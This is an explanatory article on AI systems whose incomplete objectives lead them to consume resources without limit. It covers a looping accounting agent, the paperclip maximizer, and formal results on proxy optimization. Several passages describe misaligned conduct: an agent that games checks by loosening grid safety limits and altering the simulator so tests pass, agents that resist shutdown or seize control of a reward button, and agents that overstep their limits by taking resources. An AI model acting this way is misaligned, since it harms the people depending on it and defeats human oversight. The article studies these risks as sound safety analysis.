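# Runaway resource consumption by AI systems with misspecified goals

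## What is runaway resource consumption?

Runaway resource consumption is an AI system's use of compute, energy, money or materials far beyond what anyone wanted, because the system's goal includes no penalty for using them. In a case that became public in September 2026, an accounting agent at a financial-services company repeatedly tried to repair a corrupted value in a ledger, making more than 15,000 paid calls to other software in under an hour. The bill was about $50,000, and no attacker was involved, according to Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. The best-known hypothetical case, described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003, is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. With enough power over its surroundings, the machine would turn all the matter it could reach, including living things, into paperclips and the machinery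 for making more.

An AI system that runs up a bill does far less harm than one that ends the world, but both act on objectives that contain no reason to stop.

### Objectives and what they leave out

An optimizer is a system that searches for the actions or outcomes that make some quantity, called its objective, as large or as small as possible. For example, a program that plans routes for a delivery company might look for the plan that minimizes its objective, the number of minutes the vans spend on the road.

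The managers do want short routes, but they also want low fuel bills, vans that last and drivers who come back the next day. The number of minutes is therefore a proxy objective, a stand-in for what they want, and it is misspecified because it differs from what they want. Fuel is an omitted variable, something people care about that the objective does not include. Suppose one plan takes 400 minutes and 50 litres of fuel, and another takes 399 minutes and 90 litres. The program picks the second plan because it is one minute shorter, and it would still do so if the plan used 400 extra litres instead of 40.

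*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives two reasons why designers end up with proxies instead of complete objectives. Nobody can list everything they care about, and people have the time and computing power to monitor only some of what a system does. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this problem mathematically. A person values several attributes of the world, the AI system's objective includes only some of them, and resources are limited. They prove conditions under which endlessly optimizing the incomplete objective makes the person's overall situation arbitrarily bad. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on their model and finds conditions under which a proxy can be catastrophic even when the system's objective includes every attribute that people value.

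Acquiring resources is an instrumental goal, which means a system pursues it because it helps the system reach something else. For a program that has to prove a theorem, acquiring computers becomes a goal only because having more of them makes a proof more likely. The same reasoning applies to energy and money, and to a very wide range of final goals.

### Agents and tokens

The AI systems that overspend today are mostly agents. An agent is an AI model that works with little human input, repeatedly calling tools such as a database or a search engine and reading the results. Its running costs come largely from tokens, the units of text that language models read and write, which are often words or parts of words. Providers usually bill by the token.

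An agent's token count climbs faster than its number of turns. As *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) explains, the model rereads the conversation history at every turn, including its own earlier output. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the history. Over 10 turns the model reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 tokens, or 55,000. Over 100 turns it reads about 5 million, roughly 90 times as many. An agent stuck in a loop therefore uses more tokens on each pass than on the one before.

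AI agents use many tokens even when they work properly. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that programming tasks done by agents took, on average, about 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical reasoning task that a model answers in a single round. Across 500 programming problems, the one that used the most tokens took roughly 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. This variation makes runaways hard to spot, because a very large token count may mean that an agent is stuck or only that the problem is hard. Owners sometimes discover a runaway by luck. Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the company Maxio, was out at dinner when he caught his agent wasting $1,000 in tokens. Jenkins told Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*, that this was "pretty annoying" for a single weekend.

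### Three ways consumption can run away

The paperclip machine and the accounting agent overspend for different reasons, and there is another reason that lies somewhere between them.

The paperclip machine is a maximizer, an optimizer that keeps trying to raise its score, however high it already is. A trillion and one paperclips score higher than a trillion, so every additional tonne of steel has a use. Such a system stops only when the material runs out or something else stops it. The evidence for this kind of runaway is theoretical, consisting of thought experiments and proofs about simplified models, such as the one by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Nobody has built a paperclip maximizer, and researchers disagree about whether training produces systems that pursue any fixed objective so single-mindedly.

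An AI system can also use large amounts of resources on a task with a definite end if its goal doesn't penalize using them. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, once suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. One proof would complete the task, but if extra computers make the proof even slightly likelier or quicker, and the goal doesn't penalize taking them, the program has a reason to take them.

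A mild version of this is possible wherever an agent holds the credentials to a cloud account and can rent servers for itself. The software news site InfoQ (2026) reported that the cost of a server appears in the billing data a day after the agent rents it, so until then neither the agent nor its owner can see from those data that the server is expensive. One practitioner whom InfoQ quotes recommends alerts that go off within minutes when an account rents a large machine. A person spending their own money would probably ask first whether a smaller one would do. The evidence for finite tasks is thin. It consists of an argument for the extreme version and, for the mild one, the precautions that engineers advise. Even a real bill for an oversized server would be hard to interpret, because the agent may have rented it out of bad judgment and not because it treated servers as free.

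Another kind is the runaway loop, a cycle of agent actions that keeps consuming resources after it has stopped doing useful work. The accounting agent fell into one when the tool for formatting the record failed and the agent kept retrying. Its task was to produce a corrected record, and the thousands of calls brought it no closer to finishing. Churchill objects to treating this as a breakdown, because the agent did what its builders made it to do, which was to keep trying, and nobody had given it a limit. That is a fair description of the gap in its instructions. Still, a loop differs from the other two kinds of runaway because the spending does not help even by the agent's own measure of success.

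Progress in AI could make loops rarer while making a maximizer, if anyone ever built one, more dangerous. A more capable accounting agent would probably have recognized that the repair was failing and handed the record to a person. A more capable maximizer would find more ways to turn resources into score, so it would consume more. On finite tasks, consumption could rise or fall. A more capable agent is better at finding a method that uses few resources, but it needs some reason to prefer that method.

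Loops have the most direct evidence because they produce bills, but even that evidence tends to be second-hand. The accounting case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, and Pogorelec (2026) covered it for the trade press in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. The company remains anonymous, so outsiders cannot check its logs. Mandiant also says such cases might become more common because businesses moved over the past year from AI tools that advise people to systems that carry out whole operations themselves. However, a $50,000 bill is poor evidence that a superhuman maximizer would dismantle the planet, and theorems about maximizers don't help anyone predict how often an accounting agent will get stuck.

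### Harm without hostility

Writing about dangerous AI often treats two kinds of harm as one. In a seizure of power, a system gets control of institutions, weapons or its own off switch, so that people can no longer overrule it. In harm by consumption, a system uses up or wrecks something that people needed. Harm by consumption requires no hostility and no plan to rule. The accounting agent disrupted its owner's live business transactions while trying to put the owner's books in order. People routinely harm other species in the same way. A developer who drains a marsh to build a car park destroys the frogs' habitat without bearing them any ill will.

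*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes the worst case as a very powerful agent that optimizes a flawed objective to an extreme, with no regard for human life, and classes this as "proxy gaming". That label fits only part of the problem. A system games a proxy when it exploits a loophole to score well without delivering what its designers intended. A runaway consumer may deliver exactly what they intended, such as usable paperclips or a valid proof, and still do harm through the resources it consumes in the process.

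A search for malice or secret plans to escape would therefore have found nothing in the accounting agent. Churchill makes the related point that no amount of security testing would have exposed the fault, because such testing typically simulates an attacker and there was no attack to find.

The two kinds of harm can occur together, because most resources belong to somebody, and a system that needs enormous quantities of them may do better if nobody can refuse. Whether the paperclip machine would have to conquer anyone is debatable. The accounting agent already had the access it needed, because its owner had given it permission to read and edit the billing databases.

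### Russell's statement

A short statement of the general claim behind these cases came out of a dispute in 2014. That November, in *The Myth Of AI* (2014), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier told the online magazine Edge.org that the fear of machines taking over was a kind of religious mythology. He argued that if cheap drones start killing people, the drones are the problem, and it makes little difference whether teenagers or an algorithm direct them. Several scientists wrote replies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that had long warned about advanced AI, was not part of the Edge.org discussion but responded with *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), which argued that some participants misunderstood the standard argument for the danger.

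One of the replies was *Of myths and moonshine* by Stuart Russell (2014), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell argued that an AI system could cause harm without being hostile or conscious. If its objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result very bad.

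For the delivery company, n might be four: minutes on the road, fuel, wear on the vans, and the drivers' sleep. The objective includes only minutes, so k is one. Russell claims that the other three will often end up far from what the managers would have chosen, with empty tanks and exhausted drivers. *Edge instantiation*, an article that restates the idea, gives the example of maximizing the number of smiles in the world. The best solution makes each smile as small as possible so that more fit. The article argues that such results occur because high-scoring solutions systematically tend to lie at the edge of what is possible, not because an instruction happened to be ambiguous.

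In the longer version of the comment, reproduced by the research project AI Impacts, Russell argues that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to acquire physical and computational resources, but only as a means of succeeding at its task. Together, the two ideas give a testable thesis that a system that actually optimizes an objective that leaves something out will "often" produce extreme outcomes. This is a weaker claim than "always" but a much stronger one than "sometimes".

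Russell described all this as an old story, citing the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. Midas wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold, and when his wish is granted, he can no longer eat. Food was the variable his objective omitted. In Goethe's 1797 poem, the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water but cannot remember the word that stops it. He splits the broom with an axe, and then two brooms carry water into the already flooding house. Midas's wish harmed him as soon as he tried to eat, but the apprentice's wish was sensible enough and would have done no harm if the broom had stopped when the tub was full.

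## Why does an objective that omits something push it to an extreme?

The things people care about mostly draw on the same limited stock of money, time, energy and land. When an objective rewards only some of them, the optimizer can raise its score by moving resources from an omitted variable to a rewarded one. Each further transfer raises the score again, so the optimizer continues until the omitted variable has no resources left or somebody steps in. This is the reasoning behind Russell's claim that unconstrained variables often end up at extreme values. The optimizer can sacrifice clean air or a driver's sleep even if neither obstructs it, because they use resources that would raise its score elsewhere.

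### An example with two variables

Suppose an agent runs a factory town and divides 100 units of resources between output, x, and clean air, y. The true value of a split to the townspeople is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra unit of either is worth less to them than the last, and going from 1 unit to 2 is worth as much as going from 50 to 100. The agent's proxy objective is x alone. The agent starts with 20 units in output and 80 in clean air, and moves resources from clean air to output a little at a time.

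| Output (x) | Clean air (y) | True value (ln x + ln y) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The first 30 units the agent moves make people better off. At the start they have plenty of clean air and little output, so a unit of output is worth about four times as much to them as a unit of air. Anyone checking on the town during this stretch would correctly conclude that the agent was doing a good job.

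True value peaks at an even split, where one more unit is worth the same in either use. The agent keeps going because every unit it moves raises its score by one. When output reaches 80 units, true value is back at its starting level. Cutting clean air from 2 units to 1 lowers true value by 0.69, while the extra output raises it by only 0.01, but the agent's score still rises by one. As clean air approaches zero, true value falls without limit.

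In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed a human version of this problem, in which a teacher's pay depends on pupils' test scores. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) recounts that such a teacher has an incentive to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary may therefore work better than a bonus, even though scores are easy to measure. The paper draws a parallel with self-driving cars, which are easy to reward for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing but hard to reward for accommodating other drivers so that traffic flows.

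Most teachers wouldn't abandon creative work altogether, because they care about their pupils as well as their pay. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an AI agent with similarly mixed motives. The agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, and evaluators score only some of them. Its behavior depends partly on the scores and partly on what its designers really want. Wang and Huang prove that the unscored qualities never get more effort than the designers would have chosen, and typically get less. Some may get none, unless the first bit of effort on each quality is so productive that the agent always spends something on it.

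Suppose the agent in the town gives clean air a tenth of the weight it gives output, and so maximizes ln x + 0.1 ln y. It then stops at about 91 units of output and 9 of air, where true value is 6.72. People are worse off than at the start, but clean air has not fallen to zero.

Giving the omitted variable a small weight doesn't always save it, though. If the agent maximizes x + 0.1y, every unit it moves from y to x gains 1 and loses 0.1, so it moves all of them. Clean air is in the objective and still disappears, because its weight stays the same however scarce it becomes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* gives the example of an agent that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. Its objective rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but trades one against the other at the wrong rate. The agent may serve as many meals as the budget allows and completely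 sacrifice customer satisfaction. The paper proves that objectives like this exist wherever people would hate one of the efficient ways to divide the resources, but it doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to build one.

### The general result

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend the argument to any number of variables. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L variables, s = (s₁, …, s_L). Each variable measures something that a person values, and more of it is always better. A constraint function, C, represents scarcity. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and raising any variable raises C. Each variable also has a lower bound. The agent changes the world step by step until its incomplete proxy is as high as possible. The theorems do not depend on how the agent searches.

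Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted variable in that state is at its floor. To prove this, suppose the process had settled with clean air still above its floor. The agent could lower clean air slightly, which would free some resources, because every variable uses some. It could then use those resources to increase output and raise its score, so the process had not settled.

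Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result is unsurprising and need not even be bad, since the floor might be quite comfortable. Their second theorem shows how bad things can get. For any level of well-being, however low, any incomplete proxy and any variable the proxy omits, optimizing the proxy will eventually leave the person below that level if the floor under that variable is low enough.

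The theorem shows that this is guaranteed if and only if, for every level of value, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good is compact. In this setting, that loosely means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than the chosen level, so people can't keep giving up one good thing for another forever and stay content. The town meets the condition if output and air are measured on a logarithmic scale, where zero air is infinitely far down.

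*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026) gives an example that does not meet this condition. True value is x + 2y, resources limit x + y to 5, and the proxy is y alone. Each unit of x the agent gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, no matter how much x it has already given up. The agent therefore drives x to its minimum, which is what people would have wanted.

Whether real values are more like the town or Neth's example depends on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, which is roughly how much value one more unit of resources adds when spent on a given variable. They show that, under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if sensitivity falls toward zero as a variable grows. Most goods seem to behave this way. For example, a town with no clean air would give up much more for a little of it than a town with plenty would.

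They illustrate the theorem with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only the first two in the proxy. In the calculation, overall value rises, levels off and then drops quickly. The same thing eventually happens whichever two of the four the designers choose. The formulas are invented, so the curve illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence about any actual platform.

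### How low is the floor?

The second theorem shows that optimization would be terrible if the floors were low enough, but in practice they may not be. Neth gives an example in which two variables start at 2 each, for a true value of 4. Fully optimizing one of them drives the other to zero but still raises true value slightly, to about 4.25. If both start at 3, the same process lowers true value from 6 to 4.25.

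Neth also objects that compactness fails if there is a limit to how bad things can get, even though optimizing a proxy can plainly do harm in that case too. He suggests replacing it with a condition he calls Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted variable is above its floor today, and that every possible world in which that variable is at its floor is worse than today's. Combined with the first theorem, this implies that fully optimizing the proxy is worse than doing nothing.

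In the town, Actual Balance holds if the floor under clean air is lower than 20 units. If instead a law the agent cannot break keeps at least 30 units of clean air, the agent ends at 70 and 30, where true value is 7.65. This is worse than the best possible split but better than the starting point. An incomplete objective can therefore be worth optimizing fully if something outside it keeps whatever it omits from falling too low. Crude targets are very useful to people under these conditions, because laws, budgets and physical limits provide the floors. The worry about very capable systems is partly that they could find ways around floors that have constrained everyone else.

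The theorems describe where optimization ends, but Neth notes that predicting how quickly it gets there requires further assumptions about the route. An agent that moves one unit a year, for example, may never do noticeable damage.

### Two remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two solutions. One is to make the objective refer to the full state of the world, so that the agent must keep every omitted variable at its starting value. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But in the town, an agent that must keep clean air at 80 units can do nothing, because the air was its only source of extra output. It could act only if some resources were idle, or if it had a second rewarded variable to trade against the first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also concede that it is difficult to make an agent leave alone a large set of things that nobody has listed. Penalties on an agent's overall impact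 are an attempt to do this.

The other remedy is to update the objective over time. At regular intervals the person looks at the state of the world and either issues a new proxy or switches the agent off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because an agent might wreck an omitted variable for a tiny gain in output, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. The remedy therefore requires a further assumption that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted variable only to use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. Under this assumption, small gains in the proxy are provably real gains if the person always rewards the variables with the highest sensitivity.

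For the town, this means rewarding output while output is scarce and stopping or switching to clean air once the split is even. This works only if people check often enough. If the agent moves 5 units between checks, they can catch it within 5 units of the best split. If it moves 70, output goes from 20 units to 90 before the next check, and true value falls to 6.80. The agent must also let people change its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a combination of the two remedies, with frequent updates and everything outside the current proxy frozen, leads to the best possible state.

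Neth objects that finding the variables with the highest sensitivity requires measuring all of them and knowing how much each contributes to true value, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He proposes a less ambitious approach, which he calls chill optimization, in which people build the best proxy available, let the system optimize it, and stop when things start to get worse. They need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. Even that can be hard to tell when the damage takes years to appear or has several possible causes. The approach also requires a system that allows people to switch it off.

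Some experiments support stopping early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* examines programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper reports that, across a wide range of environments and reward functions, optimizing an imperfect reward past a critical point often, though not always, lowered performance on the true objective, much as in the town. It also presents a rule for when to stop that provably avoids this decline.

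### Omitted variables that survive

Omitted variables aren't always pushed to an extreme, partly because some of them don't use any resources the optimizer needs. The proof of the first theorem relies on every variable using up resources. If lowering a variable frees none, the optimizer gains nothing by lowering it. The delivery company's program may deprive the drivers of sleep, but it will leave the river beside the depot alone, because changing the river wouldn't shorten the routes.

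This exception covers fewer cases as a system becomes able to do more. A planner that could also commission roads might need to build where the river runs, and one that could build power stations might use its water. For the paperclip maximizer, nearly everything physical competes with paperclips for resources. The claim that omitted variables go to extremes is therefore much more plausible for a system with wide powers than for a narrow one, even if both have the same objective.

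Other omitted variables rise along with the proxy, so optimizing the proxy does not sacrifice them. Wang and Huang give the example of an agent whose evaluators score accuracy but not coherence. If careful reasoning improves both, rewarding accuracy also improves coherence. They argue that this reduces the distortion, but that some remains as long as some unscored qualities are imperfectly correlated with all the scored ones.

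A correlation that holds in ordinary conditions may also break when a program optimizes for one of the correlated quantities. Shorter delivery routes usually burn less fuel, so a program that minimizes delivery time will also save fuel for most of its search. Once it has used up the improvements that help with both, the only ways left to save another minute may waste fuel, such as driving at top speed on a longer road. Neth suggests that the first theorem helps explain why correlations vanish under optimization. The proof assumes that the proxy rewards more of the variables it covers, but not that people value those variables at all. If someone cares only about health and rewards step count because the two usually go together, a sufficiently powerful optimizer will still take resources away from health to produce steps.

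An extreme outcome isn't always a mistake. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, describes a robot that earns a reward for each turn it spends in one particular square but doesn't know whether that square is on the left or the right. If it can't find out, its best choice is to go to the more likely square and stay there, even though this looks like blind fixation on one target. Armstrong argues that people fear such behavior because they know they have left something important out of the reward. In the town, they left out the fact that clean air becomes more valuable as it runs short.

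### Ordinary targets

In all the examples so far, the agent maximizes something. An agent with a modest target might seem likely to leave the rest of the world alone. Stuart Armstrong has considered an AI system that makes widgets. If its goal is to make as many as it can, or even some very large number, more control over its surroundings helps. If its goal is to make 15, which a normal workshop would produce anyway, the system appears to have no reason to do anything unusual.

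Armstrong's answer is that random events interfere with production, and an agent with an exact target has a reason to suppress them. Let v be the number of widgets and let the agent's score be −(v − 15)², so that the best possible score is zero and any miss lowers it. The average score then splits into two parts:

average score = −(variance of v) − (average of v − 15)²

The agent can bring the second part to zero by doing its job properly. The first part measures how much production fluctuates, and it reaches zero only when nothing can go wrong. If a workshop makes 15 widgets on average with a standard deviation of 2, its average score is −4. A standby production line, a private power supply and a warehouse full of steel might cut the standard deviation to 0.5 and raise the average score to −0.25. The objective doesn't penalize any of these, so the agent prefers to have them.

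The number of widgets is now ordinary, but its variance is far lower than any normal workshop would achieve, and reducing it that far takes resources. Armstrong suggests that a powerful system might build excess capacity, take control of its supply chains and remove people who could get in the way. Any smooth score that peaks at 15, not just the squared formula, penalizes fluctuations around 15. The argument's weak point is that the incentive is small. Once the workshop scores −0.25, all remaining precautions together can add only a quarter of a point, so even a small penalty for using resources would outweigh them. But a misspecified objective may not include such a penalty.

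### Would uncertainty make an agent cautious?

Armstrong treats uncertainty as a reason to acquire more, but others think it would hold an agent back. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, an online forum post about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks), disputes Russell's claim, arguing that an optimizer is likely to choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. A paperclip maximizer that could take over the whole solar system might still hesitate, because unknown physics could make its plan a poor one, or a distant civilization might notice the power it was using and destroy it. It would do better to learn more first, and to make paperclips only from resources it was sure it could spare.

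In the comments, the post's author gives a more technical version of the argument. Textbook optimization assumes that the optimizer can set its variables to any values, whatever it did before. In the real world, many choices are irreversible. For example, nobody could restore the Earth after it had fallen into a black hole. An intelligent agent should therefore avoid states it can't leave, and the author suspects, without proof, that extreme states are more often irreversible.

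The replies object to this on several grounds. One commenter points out that learning about the universe also takes resources, so an agent might gather a good part of the Earth's to build a bigger telescope and make sure that people couldn't shut it down in the meantime. Another argues that taking control of the Earth in a way humanity could not reverse is hardly extreme by cosmic standards, and that a strong enough system could do it without killing anyone and decide later whether people were worth keeping. A third expects cautious systems to lose out to a reckless one. Another objection is that an agent could justify any course of action by imagining a powerful observer who will punish everything else.

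The objection is most convincing as a claim about timing. The author concedes that the agent would eventually go on a paperclip-making spree, and that its caution probably doesn't improve humanity's chances of survival. A cautious agent protects whatever might turn out to matter for paperclips, not what matters to people. It might keep a record of human DNA and then regard human extinction as reversible.

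Whether uncertainty makes an agent consume less or more seems to depend on the easiest way to deal with it. The agent waits if waiting is enough, but if it needs spare factories or a giant telescope, it builds them. Experiments could settle only part of this. The author thinks researchers could train an agent to be careful by punishing rashness in a toy environment, but the post's claim is that a sufficiently intelligent system would become cautious by reasoning alone, before anything had punished it.

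## Do trained AI systems pursue fixed objectives in this way?

In the examples so far, somebody wrote down an objective and a program optimized it. Developers build today's AI systems differently. They first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, then improve it through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The finished model contains no line of code that states its objective. Researchers disagree about whether such a model pursues an objective at all and, if it does, whether that objective matches the one the grader used to score it.

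### Objectives over outcomes

Some researchers argue that an objective learned from data is no safer than one written by hand. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes, from deontological objectives, which score the agent's actions directly. A system that learns by copying human experts has a deontological objective. Consequentialist objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but they also leave the agent free to reach the outcome by any route.

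In their model, the designer gives the agent a proxy for people's true preferences over outcomes, which may come from code, human feedback or a list of written principles. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the course of action with the highest expected proxy score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derived harm from scarcity, but here it comes from the rarity of good outcomes. Most possible outcomes are worth almost nothing to people, so an agent with a slightly wrong proxy will probably bring about one of those.

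Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. In the first, the agent follows an uninformed policy, a rule for acting that reflects no knowledge of the world or of what people want. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot understands the world perfectly but maximizes an uninformed objective, such as the output of a random network that turns camera images into scores. It would rearrange its surroundings into whatever scored highest, and the result might look nothing like the world people know. The researchers assume this is far worse than the first outcome, set a safety threshold between the two, and count anything below it as catastrophic.

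Catastrophe in this sense requires a capable system. Suppose a coding agent maintains the software for a power grid, and its objective is to minimize outages and failed simulation tests. An incompetent agent does little damage because engineers reject its changes. A very capable agent finds that most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so it loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Outages and failed tests both stay low until there is a serious blackout.

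### How much would a designer have to specify?

The grid's designers could forbid this trick once they had thought of it, but they could not list every trick in advance. Marklund and colleagues turn this difficulty into a lower bound on how many bits of information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(t, b)

Here t is the safety threshold, and b is the value of optimizing an uninformed objective, plus an allowance for how much that value varies. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probabilities are:

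D(t, b) = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))

It grows with the amount of information needed to pick out a safe outcome. The last term, p, is the average chance that a fully informed agent could bring about the easiest outcome to achieve. Because the designer fixes the objective before the agent discovers what is attainable, the objective has to identify a list of roughly 1/p safe fallbacks rather than a single safe outcome.

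Suppose the threshold is 0.5, b is one millionth, and no single outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. D is then about 9 bits, so a safe objective needs at least 9 million bits, or about a megabyte, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues consider much larger numbers for a coding agent, where an outcome is the entire future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that there might be millions or billions of fallbacks. The alarming conclusion depends on these rough guesses as well as the theorem's formula.

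The theorem also assumes that how much people value an outcome is independent of whether it is attainable and of how much they value any other outcome. An agent that learned people enjoy a world with 1,000 oak trees would learn nothing about whether they would enjoy one with 1,001. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove another version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and people value all outcomes within a group equally. They argue that grouping hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, so a group is no easier to reach than one of its members.

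A lot depends on that last step. If a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, there is a 63% chance that at least one is attainable. The list of fallbacks then shrinks from a million to one or two. Real outcomes are presumably somewhere in between, and the paper does not estimate where.

Weaker optimization avoids the problem. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. However few bits of information the designer can supply, some proxy with only that much information beats the uninformed baseline, as long as a penalty keeps the agent close enough to its uninformed behavior. The only condition is that some of the policies that looked equally good beforehand turn out better than others. The proof shows that the first small increase from no optimization helps on average. It doesn't establish how much an agent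 can gain or when the gains turn into losses, so developers can't use it to decide where to stop. In practice, they penalize a model for drifting too far from its original version, or end training early. Marklund and colleagues also recommend agents that keep learning what people want while they work, because the theorem covers only objectives that stay fixed.

### When a means becomes an end

Learned objectives can also go wrong in a way that is directly relevant to resource consumption. People often approve of something because of what it will lead to, and a system that learns from their approval may treat it as valuable in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even slight confusion of this kind can ruin the result.

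Their example has three states. For an agent that runs a research laboratory's computers, these could be waiting for a suitable problem, holding rented servers, and solving the problem.

| State | True reward per day | Proxy reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a problem | 0 | 0 |
| Holding servers | −1 | 5 |
| Solving the problem | 100 | 100 |

Suitable problems are rare, so the agent has a 1% chance of finding one on each day it waits. When it does, it rents the servers, which cost 1 a day. It can then use them to solve the problem and go back to waiting, or keep them.

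An agent that always moves on when it can earns a true average of 0.97 a day, the best possible. Under the proxy, the same behavior earns 1.03 a day, but keeping the servers forever earns 5, so the agent rents the servers and never uses them. People then lose 1 a day, the worst possible average. Solving a problem still earns 20 times as much as a day of holding servers, but afterward the agent has to wait about 100 days again.

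The trap works with any daily reward above about 0.99, which is less than a hundredth of the prize. If the proxy merely left out the cost of the servers, holding them would score zero and the agent would keep solving problems. The trap also depends on the long wait. If the agent had a 10% chance each day of moving on, solving problems would earn 8.75 a day by the proxy, and the agent would solve them.

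Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about proxies that mix true reward with value, meaning the future reward that people expect from a state. The agent gets stuck in the middle state no matter how small value's share of the mix is, as long as the prize is large enough and the wait is long enough.

Standard methods of learning from human feedback can produce this blend. Reviewers compare short clips of an agent's behavior, and the software treats their choices as judgments of only what happens in the clips. If a reviewer prefers a clip that ends with a well-equipped laboratory because it promises results, the software learns to treat equipment as good in itself. The paper proves that if every clip shows a single step and reviewers take the future into account in this way, the learned reward can consist entirely of expected value.

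This kind of confusion has trapped agents in video games. In a 2018 study that the paper describes, an agent with a learned reward played Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward favored the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there indefinitely. The study is decent evidence for the mechanism, but the theorem covers only the three-state example. A company would also soon notice if a laboratory rented servers without solving anything. Moreover, the agent in the example keeps what it has without acquiring more. To make it accumulate servers, the proxy would have to reward each server separately.

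Designers who add a bonus by hand can avoid this problem. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues showed how to reward progress without changing which behavior is best. In the laboratory, this means rewarding the agent when it acquires the servers and subtracting the same amount when it gives them up, so that keeping them adds no reward. A bonus introduced through reviewers' judgments is harder to correct because nobody knows its size.

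### Does reward become a goal?

These arguments assume an agent that maximizes its proxy. Companies usually freeze a model's parameters before release. Marklund and colleagues concede that a frozen model is not explicitly optimizing anything, although it might behave as if it were.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that people misunderstand what reward does even during training. Reward changes a model by strengthening whatever led to the reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. The reward reinforces the robot's habits of recognizing trash, picking it up and dropping it in the can. If the robot later works out that the button delivers the reward, it has no particular reason to press it, because training never reinforced thoughts about buttons.

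Turner argues that selecting for models that get a lot of reward need not produce models that want reward, because training selects equally for everything that goes along with it. If a robot is rewarded for reaching a goal that is also the only red object in the room, training favors robots that seek reward, the goal or red things. He adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they did not come to value that above everything else.

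If Turner is right, training a model on an objective that ignores the price of electricity does not necessarily make it seek unlimited electricity. The robot may just pick up trash when it sees some and do nothing in a clean street. But his argument mostly changes the source of the danger rather than removing it. He expects training to produce agents that care about something, such as having the trash put away, and he thinks a clever one would leave the button alone because pressing it might change what it cares about. An agent capable of that reasoning could also conclude that a larger fleet of trucks would help. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, says in it that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values.

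Turner's essay covers only policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust how likely a model is to take each action, and not agents that plan by searching for high-reward outcomes. He has also conceded that he overlooked that language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, because they have read about it. Training could therefore reinforce reasoning about reward after all. *Physics of RL*, an online post, uses a toy mathematical model to suggest that this becomes more likely as the training tasks become more varied. Working out what the grader will reward helps on every task, so it is reinforced more often than a habit that helps on only one.

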